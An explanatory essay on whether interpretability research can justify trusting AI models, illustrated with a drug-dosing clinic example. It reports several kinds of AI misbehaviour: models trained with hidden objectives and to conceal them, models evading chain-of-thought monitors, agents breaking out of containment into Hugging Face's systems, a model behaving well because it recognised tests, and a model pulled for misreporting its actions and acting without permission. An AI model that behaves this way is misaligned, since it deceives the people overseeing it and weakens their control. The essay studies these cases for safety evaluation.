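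Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, worked with the same kinds of small models. They report that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as exactly zero, which would be the most dangerous mistake in a safety check. Their own method works in stages, each time keeping the activations that come closest to producing the rare output and generating new ones near them. If one activation in ten passes each stage, nine stages reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. The method was often more accurate than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, as they probably would for a clinic worried about fatal overdoses, extrapolation could do better because it tends to guess too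 high.

ARC's latest method calculates from a network's weights how the spread of activations changes from one layer to the next, without running the network (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the researchers used about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing a probability of zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695. Their method estimated the probabilities of events 100 times rarer than this with a typical error of less than 30%. But these networks were untrained, with random weights. The researchers expect trained networks to be much harder, and think a method for them would probably need information about how training produced the weights. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*,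 ARC says it is a long way from training the most capable models with such methods.

Even a working estimator would depend on knowing how the parts of a model are related. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸. If researchers know the conditions are independent, they can estimate each one separately with about three million runs in total, instead of the 10¹⁸ that direct sampling would take. But if all three have a common cause, they may always occur together, and the true probability is then one in a million, a trillion times higher. A model that misbehaves only after receiving a signal has such a common cause. Researchers who haven't explained the part of the network that detects the signal could easily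 assume the conditions are independent.

### Running only the part that is understood

One reply to Nanda's post proposes removing the unexplained part. If researchers understand 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. Any mechanism for deception in the other 0.1% would be gone, so researchers wouldn't have to prove that none had existed. The writer hopes the remaining part would be capable enough to do research, or to supervise other systems while researchers explained more.

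Running only the understood part of a model would, if it worked, be the best answer to the difficulty of proving a negative, because people would only have to measure whether the reduced model was still useful. The measurements so far are discouraging. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Replacing every layer would presumably make its predictions even worse. The attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku avoid this loss only by adding error nodes for whatever the features miss, and anyone running only the understood part would have to delete those nodes.

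Explanations of single components are no better. The dialogue on the usefulness of mechanistic interpretability describes an attention head in GPT-2 Small that makes the model less likely to repeat certain words. When researchers kept only the behaviour that fitted this description, they preserved 77% of the head's contribution to the model's predictions. A more specific explanation preserved only 30 to 40%. Another type of head continues repeated sequences. If "Anna Smith" has already appeared, for example, it makes "Smith" more likely after the next "Anna". The dialogue's participants guess that a simple program that did exactly this would recover 10 to 20% of what such heads contribute.

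Some of the loss may come from the replacement itself, since the rest of the network was trained on inputs in their usual form. Researchers could retrain the rest on the new inputs and might recover much of the performance, but they would then have new weights to explain.

As with restricting a model to tested uses, a dosing program could afford the loss more easily than a general assistant could.

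In response to the proposal, Nanda argues that a reconstruction can carry information nobody has explained. Suppose the clinic's model has a feature that researchers labelled "child", and its strength is usually about 5. The reconstruction passes on the exact value. If that value is 5.00 for ordinary requests and 5.03 for requests that look like tests, later layers can use the difference to distinguish the two, even though the model is supposedly understood. The label may also be slightly wrong, so that the feature tracks something the researchers did not intend to keep.

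They could guard against this by rounding the strengths, or by computing them from the labels alone, so that the reduced model would use only what they had explained. It would then probably perform even worse. Nanda accepts that a stricter definition of understanding might fix the problem, though he would still worry about what could emerge from a great many rules of thumb that each make sense alone. He mainly doubts whether anyone can get to 99.9%, but he thinks the proposal might well help if they could.

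### Auditing games

Researchers can also find out how much an unexplained part matters by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. Developers often train models using a second program that scores their replies, and this model had learned to give whatever replies it predicted such a program would score highly, including ones that exploited the program's mistakes. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model requests and did not find it.

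None of the teams had anything like a full explanation of the model, so this is good evidence that partial understanding can be enough to find a serious fault. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because besides studying the model's features with sparse autoencoders, the successful teams searched the training data and tried to provoke the model into showing the fault.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated the game and made it much larger in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country, or opposition to AI regulation. They planted the behaviour in half of the versions by training on example conversations that displayed it, and in the other half by training on invented documents that described it. They then trained all 56 not to confess, using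 a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest.

The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with each version and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools had a further model write many varied prompts for the version under investigation, without looking inside it. One of these tools had the version continue raw text, with no user or assistant turns, and raised the success rate to 58.0%.

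Tools that used the model's internals helped somewhat on the easiest versions, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On average, they raised the success rate on these versions from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on versions trained on conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any version, and steering the model towards honesty made the investigator perform worse. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator didn't always use the good evidence a tool could provide. Sometimes it hardly used the tool, and sometimes it failed to distinguish the evidence from noise or interpret it. A better investigator might therefore get more from the same tools.

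Like a calibration, an auditor's success rate in such games may not hold outside the conditions in which it was measured. The best tool succeeded in about 85% of runs on the versions trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the versions trained on conversations if all groups count equally. The hidden behaviours were the same in both groups, and only the way of planting them differed. Nobody knows which group a fault that arose accidentally in ordinary training would resemble.

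Unlike the clinic's situation, all 56 versions of the game are known to have something to find, and the investigator must make ten guesses whatever it sees. The results don't show how often it would report a fault in a harmless model, or whether it could recognise that a model is harmless. An auditor who knows that a fault exists also has a reason to keep looking, but the clinic's auditor wouldn't know whether there was one and would have to decide when to stop.

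Repeating the audit with the same method has limited value because the method has trouble finding the same faults each time. With chat alone, the investigator discovered a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from an automated testing program, it found the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. Five audits with different tools would be more useful than five with the same tool, but all five could still miss a kind of fault that none of the tools reveals.

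### What would settle the dispute

Experiments could answer much of this. For rare outputs, researchers could plant a fault in a trained language model that occurs on one request in a billion, with a trigger that no search could find. If a method that uses the activations or weights estimated roughly that rate, and a far lower one for a copy without the fault, people would have some reason to ignore the part of the model they hadn't explained. Current methods have passed only easier tests, on models with a few layers or with random weights.

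Supporters of running only the understood part could build a model from explained components, round the strengths of its features, and compare it with the original on the hardest tasks the original can do. Comparing averages over ordinary text would not be enough, as the GPT-4 figures illustrate. If the reduced model matched the original on those hardest tasks, the unexplained part would no longer matter, because nobody would need to run it.

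To test whether auditors can recognize a model without faults, auditing games would have to include harmless models, let auditors answer that they had found nothing, and use faults planted by people who kept their methods secret. If auditors could still tell the harmless models from the faulty ones each time the methods changed, a clean audit would be evidence that a model had no fault. If they at first missed the faults planted by each new method, a clean audit would be evidence only against the kinds of fault they had already learned to find.

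## Whether the explanation itself can be trusted

The clinic also has to decide how much to trust the explanations researchers can give of parts of the model. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of the brain that seemed to respond. The scanner had recorded so many small regions that some matched the photographs by chance, and the analysis didn't correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar false discoveries in AI. Many methods for explaining neural networks give plausible results even when the weights are random, so there is no learned mechanism to find.

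If researchers report that the clinic's model multiplies weight by the dose per kilogram, the clinic also needs some reason to trust the interpretability method they used.

### Many explanations of one small network

Suppose a network has to detect whether exactly one of two switches is on. It could check whether at least one is on and whether both are on, and output yes if the first is true and the second isn't. Or it could check whether only the left one is on and whether only the right one is on, and output yes if either is true. The two methods always give the same output, but their intermediate steps differ.

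Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network on this task that was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, with two hidden layers of three neurons. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. On average, they could read each circuit as a series of logical steps in 535.8 different ways, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started with two algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for them in the network. They found both with perfect scores, and 159 ways of matching them to the neurons.

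When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. There may be so many partly because the task is so simple. Two switches have only four settings, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The number of explanations fell when they trained networks on several such tasks at once, but it stopped falling beyond four tasks.

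Language models have the same problem. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, returned to the behaviour in which GPT-2 infers that Tom gave the bag to Anna. They found a set of 1,158 connections that could do this with all the others switched off, then searched for a second set that overlapped with it as little as possible. The second set had 1,289 connections, only 96 of them shared with the first. With either set, the model always ranked the right name above the wrong one. Switching off either set alone reduced accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing, so each looked like *the* mechanism. But GPT-2 has over 30,000 such connections, and a search through that many may assemble a set that can do the task but isn't what the model normally uses.

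Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed, but those found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another, which is close to the difference between the clinic's two models. The method detected the difference in all six transformers where they had confirmed that copying and recall used different components.

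*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite result, that its own circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. So researchers can't assume that rival explanations are equivalent, and have to test each one on the inputs that produced the others.

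### When the map does the work

Interchange interventions depend on the researcher's map between variables and activations. Researchers usually allow only simple maps, in which a variable corresponds to one or more directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a researcher who allows arbitrarily complicated maps can match any network that does a task to any algorithm for that task, with a perfect score.

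The main assumptions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and that, for any given output, some setting of the layer's activations would produce it. A complicated enough map can then identify the prescription from the activations and compute the algorithm's variables itself. When the researcher changes a variable, the map selects activations that make the network return the answer the algorithm requires. With such a map, she could appear to show that the clinic's look-up model multiplies.

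Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On the task with Anna and Tom, the maps matched an algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. But a map scored low when tested on names that weren't in its training data.

Philosophers had met this problem before. If any correspondence between physical states and the steps of a program counts, then almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) link which correspondences to allow with whether an explanation generalises and predicts.

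One reply is to allow only linear maps. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the scores of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as a good measure's scores should. But models may store some information in ways that no linear map can find, and linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes linear maps that link causally unrelated features and so appear to find the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

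*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had already explained how swapping activations along a single direction can create such an illusion. For example, the clinic's model could contain two numbers. The first equals the patient's weight, but no later layer uses it, because the model gets the weight it uses from somewhere else. The second is always zero in ordinary use, but if anything raised it, later layers would add 30 milligrams to the dose for each unit.

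The two numbers are (18, 0) for the 18-kilogram child and (36, 0) for a 36-kilogram child. A researcher copies the activation from the second run into the first along the diagonal direction between the two numbers. This raises each number by half the difference in weight, to (27, 9). The second number now adds 9 × 30 = 270 milligrams, so the dose rises from 270 to 540, as it would if she had found where the model stores the weight. The same method works for any two children who need this drug. Swapping each number separately would reveal her mistake, because neither swap changes the dose.

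According to Méloux and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied to the 2023 paper partly by saying that such an explanation still lets people predict and control the model. That may be enough for someone who only wants to steer the model, but the clinic wants to know what it does when nobody intervenes, and the diagonal direction has no effect on that.

### Choosing between rival explanations

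A better defence is to require an explanation to predict the results of interventions and inputs that weren't used to find it. Suppose two explanations fit all 3,000 swaps on children of 10 to 40 kilograms. In the first, the model multiplies. In the second, it looks up the stored doses for the two nearest weights and returns a value in between. For a baby of 0.9 kilograms, the first predicts 13.5 milligrams and the second probably doesn't, so the researchers should test that weight. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise recommends more targeted interventions when several mechanisms could each produce a behaviour on their own. Sometimes the model has two mechanisms, and the clinic then needs to know which one determines the output when their results differ.

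People might also accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Having two formulations doesn't make either one less reliable for designing a bridge. Accepting several explanations seems right for the clinic too, provided that they make the same predictions for the patients it will treat. But researchers can check this only if they keep looking for other explanations after finding one that passes.

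### Testing the methods on known cases

Researchers can calibrate an interpretability method on networks for which they already know the right answer. The simplest is a network with random weights, which hasn't learned anything.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on versions of them with random weights. A language model described each feature, and the researchers scored the description by how well a model could use it to tell where the feature was active. In the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the trained and random versions got similar scores. The features of the random versions mostly responded to one word or a few, which makes sense because even a random network passes on some information about which word it received.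 A description such as "active on the word *fish*" can therefore be accurate without revealing anything the network has learned. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but the usual scores did not reflect this difference.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised part of the autoencoder. They fixed either its encoder or its list of directions at random values, or kept the directions close to random ones, and trained the rest. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

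| What the score measures | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions of features match their activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well features pick out known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely editing features changes chosen facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Autoencoders whose directions were kept "close to random" could still learn a good deal, because each direction could move by up to about 37 degrees, which is a lot in a space with thousands of dimensions. Even so, a score that hardly changes when part of the autoencoder is random is weak evidence that the autoencoder works.

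Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, about 20 of which were active at a time. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. In an easier version, where all the features were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9% and one of the others recovered 3 of the 3,200.

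Researchers can test methods for finding circuits by planting a whole mechanism in a model. A tool called Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the algorithm it runs is known, but these weights look unlike those produced by training. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore trains transformers to contain a known circuit while keeping their weights and activations similar to ordinary ones, and uses them to measure how accurately a method finds the circuit. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that results on Tracr models may still not carry over to naturally trained ones. Chen and colleagues object that these benchmarks assume a single correct mechanism, so a method could be penalized for finding a second circuit that also works. Failing on a planted circuit is still a good reason to distrust a method,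 but passing is only modest evidence that it will succeed on the clinic's model.

The result of a test also depends on how it is done. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that a circuit's faithfulness score can depend heavily on seemingly trivial choices about how to switch off the rest of the network. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting neurons to zero gave completely different results from replacing their activations with those from other inputs. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, instead of only the connections selected for the circuit, could raise its accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. The size of the components matters too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were similar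 across examples but also across tasks, while circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

### Explanations written by other models

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so language models write most of the labels. Newer systems describe a whole set of activations in words. One kind, the natural language autoencoder, consists of two language models that researchers train together:

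1. The verbalizer receives the activations **h** from one layer of the model under study, at one token, and writes a description in English.
2. The reconstructor receives only this description and tries to reproduce the activations. Call its attempt **ĥ**.
3. Training makes the squared distance between **h** and **ĥ** as small as possible.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the description replaces the numerical code used in a sparse autoencoder. Before training the two parts together, developers train both on summaries that another model, Claude, wrote of the preceding text.

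An auditor could read such a description far more easily than a list of numbers. But the training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activations, whether or not they are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from a system by the researcher Chalnev picked out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the system did. Chalnev concluded that the high figure mostly confirmed that the system's two parts worked together, not that the descriptions were good.

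The verbalizer may also guess the text that the model is reading and paraphrase it. A description such as "a nurse is asking about a child's dose" could be true and still add nothing to what the auditor could learn from the request. The verbalizer might also share weaknesses with the model. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), both parts of the autoencoder start as copies of the model under study, Qwen3-8B. If such a model had learned to avoid a subject, its copy might avoid it as well.

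An auditor who simply believes these descriptions is trusting a second unexplained model instead of the first. Asking a third model to check the second would repeat the problem. A check avoids this problem if it ultimately relies on something that doesn't depend on any model's account, such as a fact that somebody planted.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of this sort on 12 models that had learned to hint at a secret word (*moon*, *ship* or *snow*) without saying it. The verbalizers had been trained on the original models, which had no secret, but they still named the word in 14 to 27% of the places where they described the activations, although none of the prompts contained it. That is better evidence than accurate reconstruction. Such a test is cleanest before the model has given any hints, because a verbalizer could guess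 *moon* from "it shines at night". An auditor also needs to know how often a verbalizer names secrets that don't exist.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* instead checks descriptions of a model's activations against facts about people. It takes English essays by native speakers of nine languages and tests whether the descriptions reveal the writer's native language, which the model may not state when asked. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) checks a different method for reading concepts from activations. It keeps the list of possible concepts fixed and swaps the activations to see whether the ranking of concepts changes.

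The clinic's researchers could also test a description by editing it. If it mentions a child of 18 kilograms, they could change this to 36, have the reconstructor turn the edited description into activations, and put those into the model. If the model then gave a dose of 540 milligrams, that would be good evidence that the words about weight correspond to something it uses. They should also rephrase the description without changing its meaning. If the reconstruction then fails, the two parts were probably using the exact wording to pass information that its ordinary meaning doesn't convey.

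### Which standards matter for trust

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi gather criteria for good explanations from the philosophy of science. These include accuracy, simplicity, unifying separate facts, and making claims that could turn out false. Another, from the physicist David Deutsch, is that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil it.

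For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, it matters most that the explanation could be proved false. If the clinic's model multiplies, the clinic can predict how the dose will change for a baby the model was never tested on, and that prediction could be wrong. The explanation should also be hard to vary, for a similar reason. Many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted are easy to vary, because someone can swap one set of intermediate steps for another and the tests still pass, so the clinic can't rely on those steps.

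Simplicity deserves less weight. Méloux and colleagues found that it couldn't single out one explanation, and a network trained on messy text may well have a messy mechanism. Simplicity is still useful as a limit on the maps between an explanation and the model's internals, because a complex map might itself perform the computation credited to the model. Unification matters when a model receives new kinds of input. If one tested rule covers both adults and children, there is more reason to expect it to cover babies than if each group had a separate rule.

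Williams and colleagues expect a mechanistic explanation to name parts and show how they work together, a useful standard for explanations in words. "The model is working out a child's dose" does neither. It may be a good place to start investigating, but it doesn't yet explain how the model gets its answer.

### An experiment on rival explanations

A contest could settle much of this dispute. The organisers would prepare some networks with a planted mechanism, some with two mechanisms that produce the same outputs in ordinary use, some trained in the usual way, and some with random weights. Several teams would explain the networks without knowing which kind each one was. The organisers would then choose new inputs and interventions for which the teams' explanations implied different results, and each team would commit to its predictions before seeing the results. Another team would predict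 the same results using only the networks' past inputs and outputs.

If explanations that looked different all predicted well, people could stop worrying about which was the true one. If the explanations passed the usual tests but predicted no better than the team that never looked inside, passing those tests would be little reason for trust. Nobody knows the true mechanisms of the networks trained in the usual way, but anyone can run them to check a prediction. Those checks would show whether success with planted mechanisms carries over.

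The same contest could include verbalizers, with secrets planted in only some of the models. Their descriptions would need to reveal more than a system could find by reading only the text, and they should not describe a secret when none was planted.

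## How the requirement should rise with the stakes, and what developers accept now

The clinic might also use its model to write appointment reminders. If one reminder in 1,000 gives the wrong time, a patient sits in the waiting room for an hour. The same rate of badly wrong doses may kill a child, so most people would want stronger evidence before trusting the model with doses.

Suppose each correct output saves the clinic an amount *b*, and each wrong one costs it *L*. If the error rate is *p*, using the model pays only when *pL* is less than *b*. After *n* tests without an error, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. A cautious clinic that treats this bound as the true rate therefore needs

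*n* > 3*L*/*b*.

If a wrong reminder does 100 times as much harm as a correct one does good, 300 tests without an error are enough. If the ratio for a medication dose is 100,000, the clinic needs 300,000 such tests. The number of tests needed rises in proportion to the possible harm, and for a catastrophe it is far more than anyone could run.

The evidence needed therefore depends on how the model is used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise ties a safety case to the context in which the system is deployed, so the clinic's model could meet the requirement for reminders but not for doses. But a model that can break into computer systems might do great harm even if its only job is writing reminders, so some people tie the requirement to what a model can do as well as to its use.

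### More understanding for more capable models

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger proposed requiring developers to understand their models better as the models become more capable. Evaluators would measure a model's capabilities and judge whether its developer understands what sort of model the training produced and why. Hubinger would keep behavioural tests too, partly because they might catch the first deceptive model, which researchers could then study.

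The proposal doesn't require mechanistic interpretability. The best methods may change, and Hubinger expects people to accept a standard more readily if it leaves the method open. The developer of the clinic's model could instead use evidence from its training, for example by showing which dosing examples the model learned from and why those would teach it to multiply.

Hubinger wants such a standard early partly because, if passing an outside behavioural test comes to mean that a model is safe, developers will have little reason to do the harder work of making sure that it isn't deceptive. Hubinger also suspects that catching a deceptive model may be harder than training one that never becomes deceptive, because a deceptive model would try to avoid detection.

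In later comments on the post, Hubinger added that the standard should concern worst-case performance rather than the average over a narrow range of inputs. Causal scrubbing falls short because it measures average performance.

Hubinger acknowledges a large gap in the proposal. Nobody knows what would count as proof that someone understands a model, and it isn't clear that anyone has yet understood one well enough to catch dangerous failures. Auditing games don't fill the gap, because they measure the quality of the auditors' tools rather than how well anyone understands a particular model.

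Hubinger suggests a partial test of whether developers can remove a fault using only deletions from the training data. If they think the clinic's model confuses micrograms with milligrams because of one badly scanned handbook, they could delete the handbook, retrain the model and see whether the confusion disappears. Adding 1,000 corrected examples might also remove the confusion, but they could do that without knowing its cause. Hubinger agrees that retraining the largest models for this test would cost too much, and hoped for a cheaper approximation.

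A milder version would require developers to explain each failure after it happens. Hubinger thinks this might be enough if AI progress is slow, since explaining every past failure is a fairly demanding standard. But this requirement would not protect against an irreversible first failure.

Requiring more understanding of more capable models seems right, because they can do more damage and are better at passing tests they shouldn't pass. But until someone can measure understanding, evaluators can't say how much is enough.

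### Restriction and monitoring as substitutes

Someone could agree that the requirement should rise with the stakes but deny that it should be about understanding. Laboratories study dangerous viruses that nobody fully understands, and they use better containment for the more dangerous ones.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards while still developing it. The requirements rise with capability, as Hubinger wanted, but they concern safeguards rather than understanding of how the model works.

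OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company relies heavily on isolation during training, when it is least sure that a model will behave as intended. The model runs in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, on machines with no internet connection. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models then try to break out of the sandbox so that staff can find gaps in it.

OpenAI also monitors what its models do. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect a model's activations at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious breach is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The system adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it watches. Business Today's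 *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* also describes probes on internal activity as the first layer, after which other models review the reasoning and actions. OpenAI therefore uses a model's internals to detect possible problems, which doesn't require anyone to explain how the model reaches its decisions.

Containment has an advantage over understanding because it doesn't require anyone to prove that a model has no hidden aims. A model on a machine with no outside connection can't send a message out, whatever its aims. The clinic would be using the same approach if its software refused every request involving a baby.

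But after its agents broke into the systems of the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. It also expects to depend more on alignment, meaning that a model acts as its developers intend, as models get broader access. That seems unavoidable, because a coding assistant needs access to people's files to be useful, and each added permission weakens its containment.

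Monitoring can also get weaker as models improve. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade monitors that read their chain of thought. The evidence came mainly from tests in which staff had told the model to evade monitoring. Astra was also less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still took the trend seriously and called for ways of auditing a model that go beyond its chain of thought. If a safeguard becomes less reliable with each more capable model, it can't replace understanding at every level of capability.

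### What Anthropic found inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it published a system card, a document describing how it had tested the model. One test used 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as deleting evidence against the model. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in over 80% its output included a remark that the situation looked like a test.

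Someone who applied the clinic's arithmetic would conclude that the true rate was probably below 3%. That conclusion holds only for situations like those in the test, and most of those were ones that the model recognised as tests. Anthropic therefore looked inside the model:

1. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a version from early in the later stage of training and used it to compare that version with the final model. Features for fake, fictional and machine-generated content were among those whose activity had risen most on tests of misbehaviour.
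2. They collected 14 directions that might help the model recognise a test. Ten were features from the autoencoder. They found the other four by subtracting the activations for one sentence, such as "The following is a real scenario", from those for its opposite.
3. They pushed the model's activations away from one direction at a time while it worked through the scenarios.
4. They did the same with ten features picked at random.

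Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often, and suppressing some also made it misbehave, in up to 8 or 9% of the scenarios. That figure is the highest of 14 attempts, so it probably overstates the usual effect. Most of the other directions gave between 1 and 5%, or zero. The random features never produced misbehaviour, so arbitrary disturbance to the model doesn't explain the effect.

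The effect was smaller or absent in other tests:

| Test | How often Sonnet 4.5 said it was a test | Misbehaviour, normally | Misbehaviour, with recognition suppressed | Misbehaviour by Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

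Another experiment suggested that the model sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it. The researchers exaggerated the difference between two models' scores for each possible next token by calculating

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score).

If Sonnet 4 gives a token a score of 2 and Sonnet 4.5 gives it 3, then with α = 1 the amplified score is 4. The amplified model identified scenarios as tests more often and earlier, including one where the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 hadn't mentioned testing. In another scenario, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete incriminating files without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction for being tested, the model deleted the files.

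Anthropic did not know how recognising a test changed the model's behaviour. Its researchers suspected that noticing a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. They couldn't rule out that some of their directions mixed recognition of tests with good conduct, in which case suppressing those directions would weaken both. They also thought the intervention might have impaired the model's reasoning in the scenario with the files.

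In longer tests run by another AI model, suppression mostly made Sonnet 4.5 go along with bad instructions. In one scenario it managed a mine, learned that toxic runoff was poisoning people downstream, and went on maximising production. It showed no sign of pursuing aims of its own. The researchers also examined 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model without intervening. The features' activity only weakly predicted which replies would be bad, so recognition accounts for a small part of the variation.

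The improvement over Sonnet 4 therefore seems real, although its size is uncertain. Even with its recognition of tests suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than Sonnet 4. thezvi adds in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model also improved in tests that could just as easily have been real conversations. But Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, couldn't rule out that recognition partly explained the model's low rates of deception. The rates measured with recognition suppressed aren't an upper limit either, because the interventions may not have removed it completely.

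Anthropic released the model under ASL-3, the third level of its safety policy, after automated tests of dangerous capabilities and comparisons with earlier models. The internal evidence did not determine which safeguards it applied, but it changed how Anthropic interpreted its behavioural results and gave it a reason to build more realistic tests. Anthropic recommended making such internal audits a standard part of testing before release. It also warned that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests probably wouldn't be enough, because someone would still have to see it act in realistic, high-stakes situations.

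Anthropic would have failed to meet even the mildest version of Hubinger's standard here, which requires only an explanation after the event. It had detected the effect and could change it, but couldn't explain it.

### Later Anthropic models

Two weeks later Anthropic had the same problem with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. According to its system card, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic chose not to publish full results for scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. Haiku had often remarked that these were tests, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised them when it didn't say so. Anthropic distrusted its own favourable results because of what the model wrote and how similar the scenarios were to each other, and didn't need evidence from the model's internals to do so.

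In February 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 again described an alignment assessment that looked for a very wide range of bad behaviour, including in unusual and extreme scenarios. Research on internals continued alongside such assessments, but the Jacobian lens study, which linked recognising a test with avoiding blackmail, came out after people had been using Sonnet 4.5 for nine months.

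### What OpenAI's decisions rested on in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on the basis of behavioural tests. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, who told the Wall Street Journal that the model had become less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

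Nobody needed to understand the model's mechanisms to make that decision. If a model deceives its testers, that is a good reason not to release it, whatever the cause. Understanding mechanisms would matter more for a model that had passed the same tests, because the testers would have to work out whether it had passed for the right reasons.

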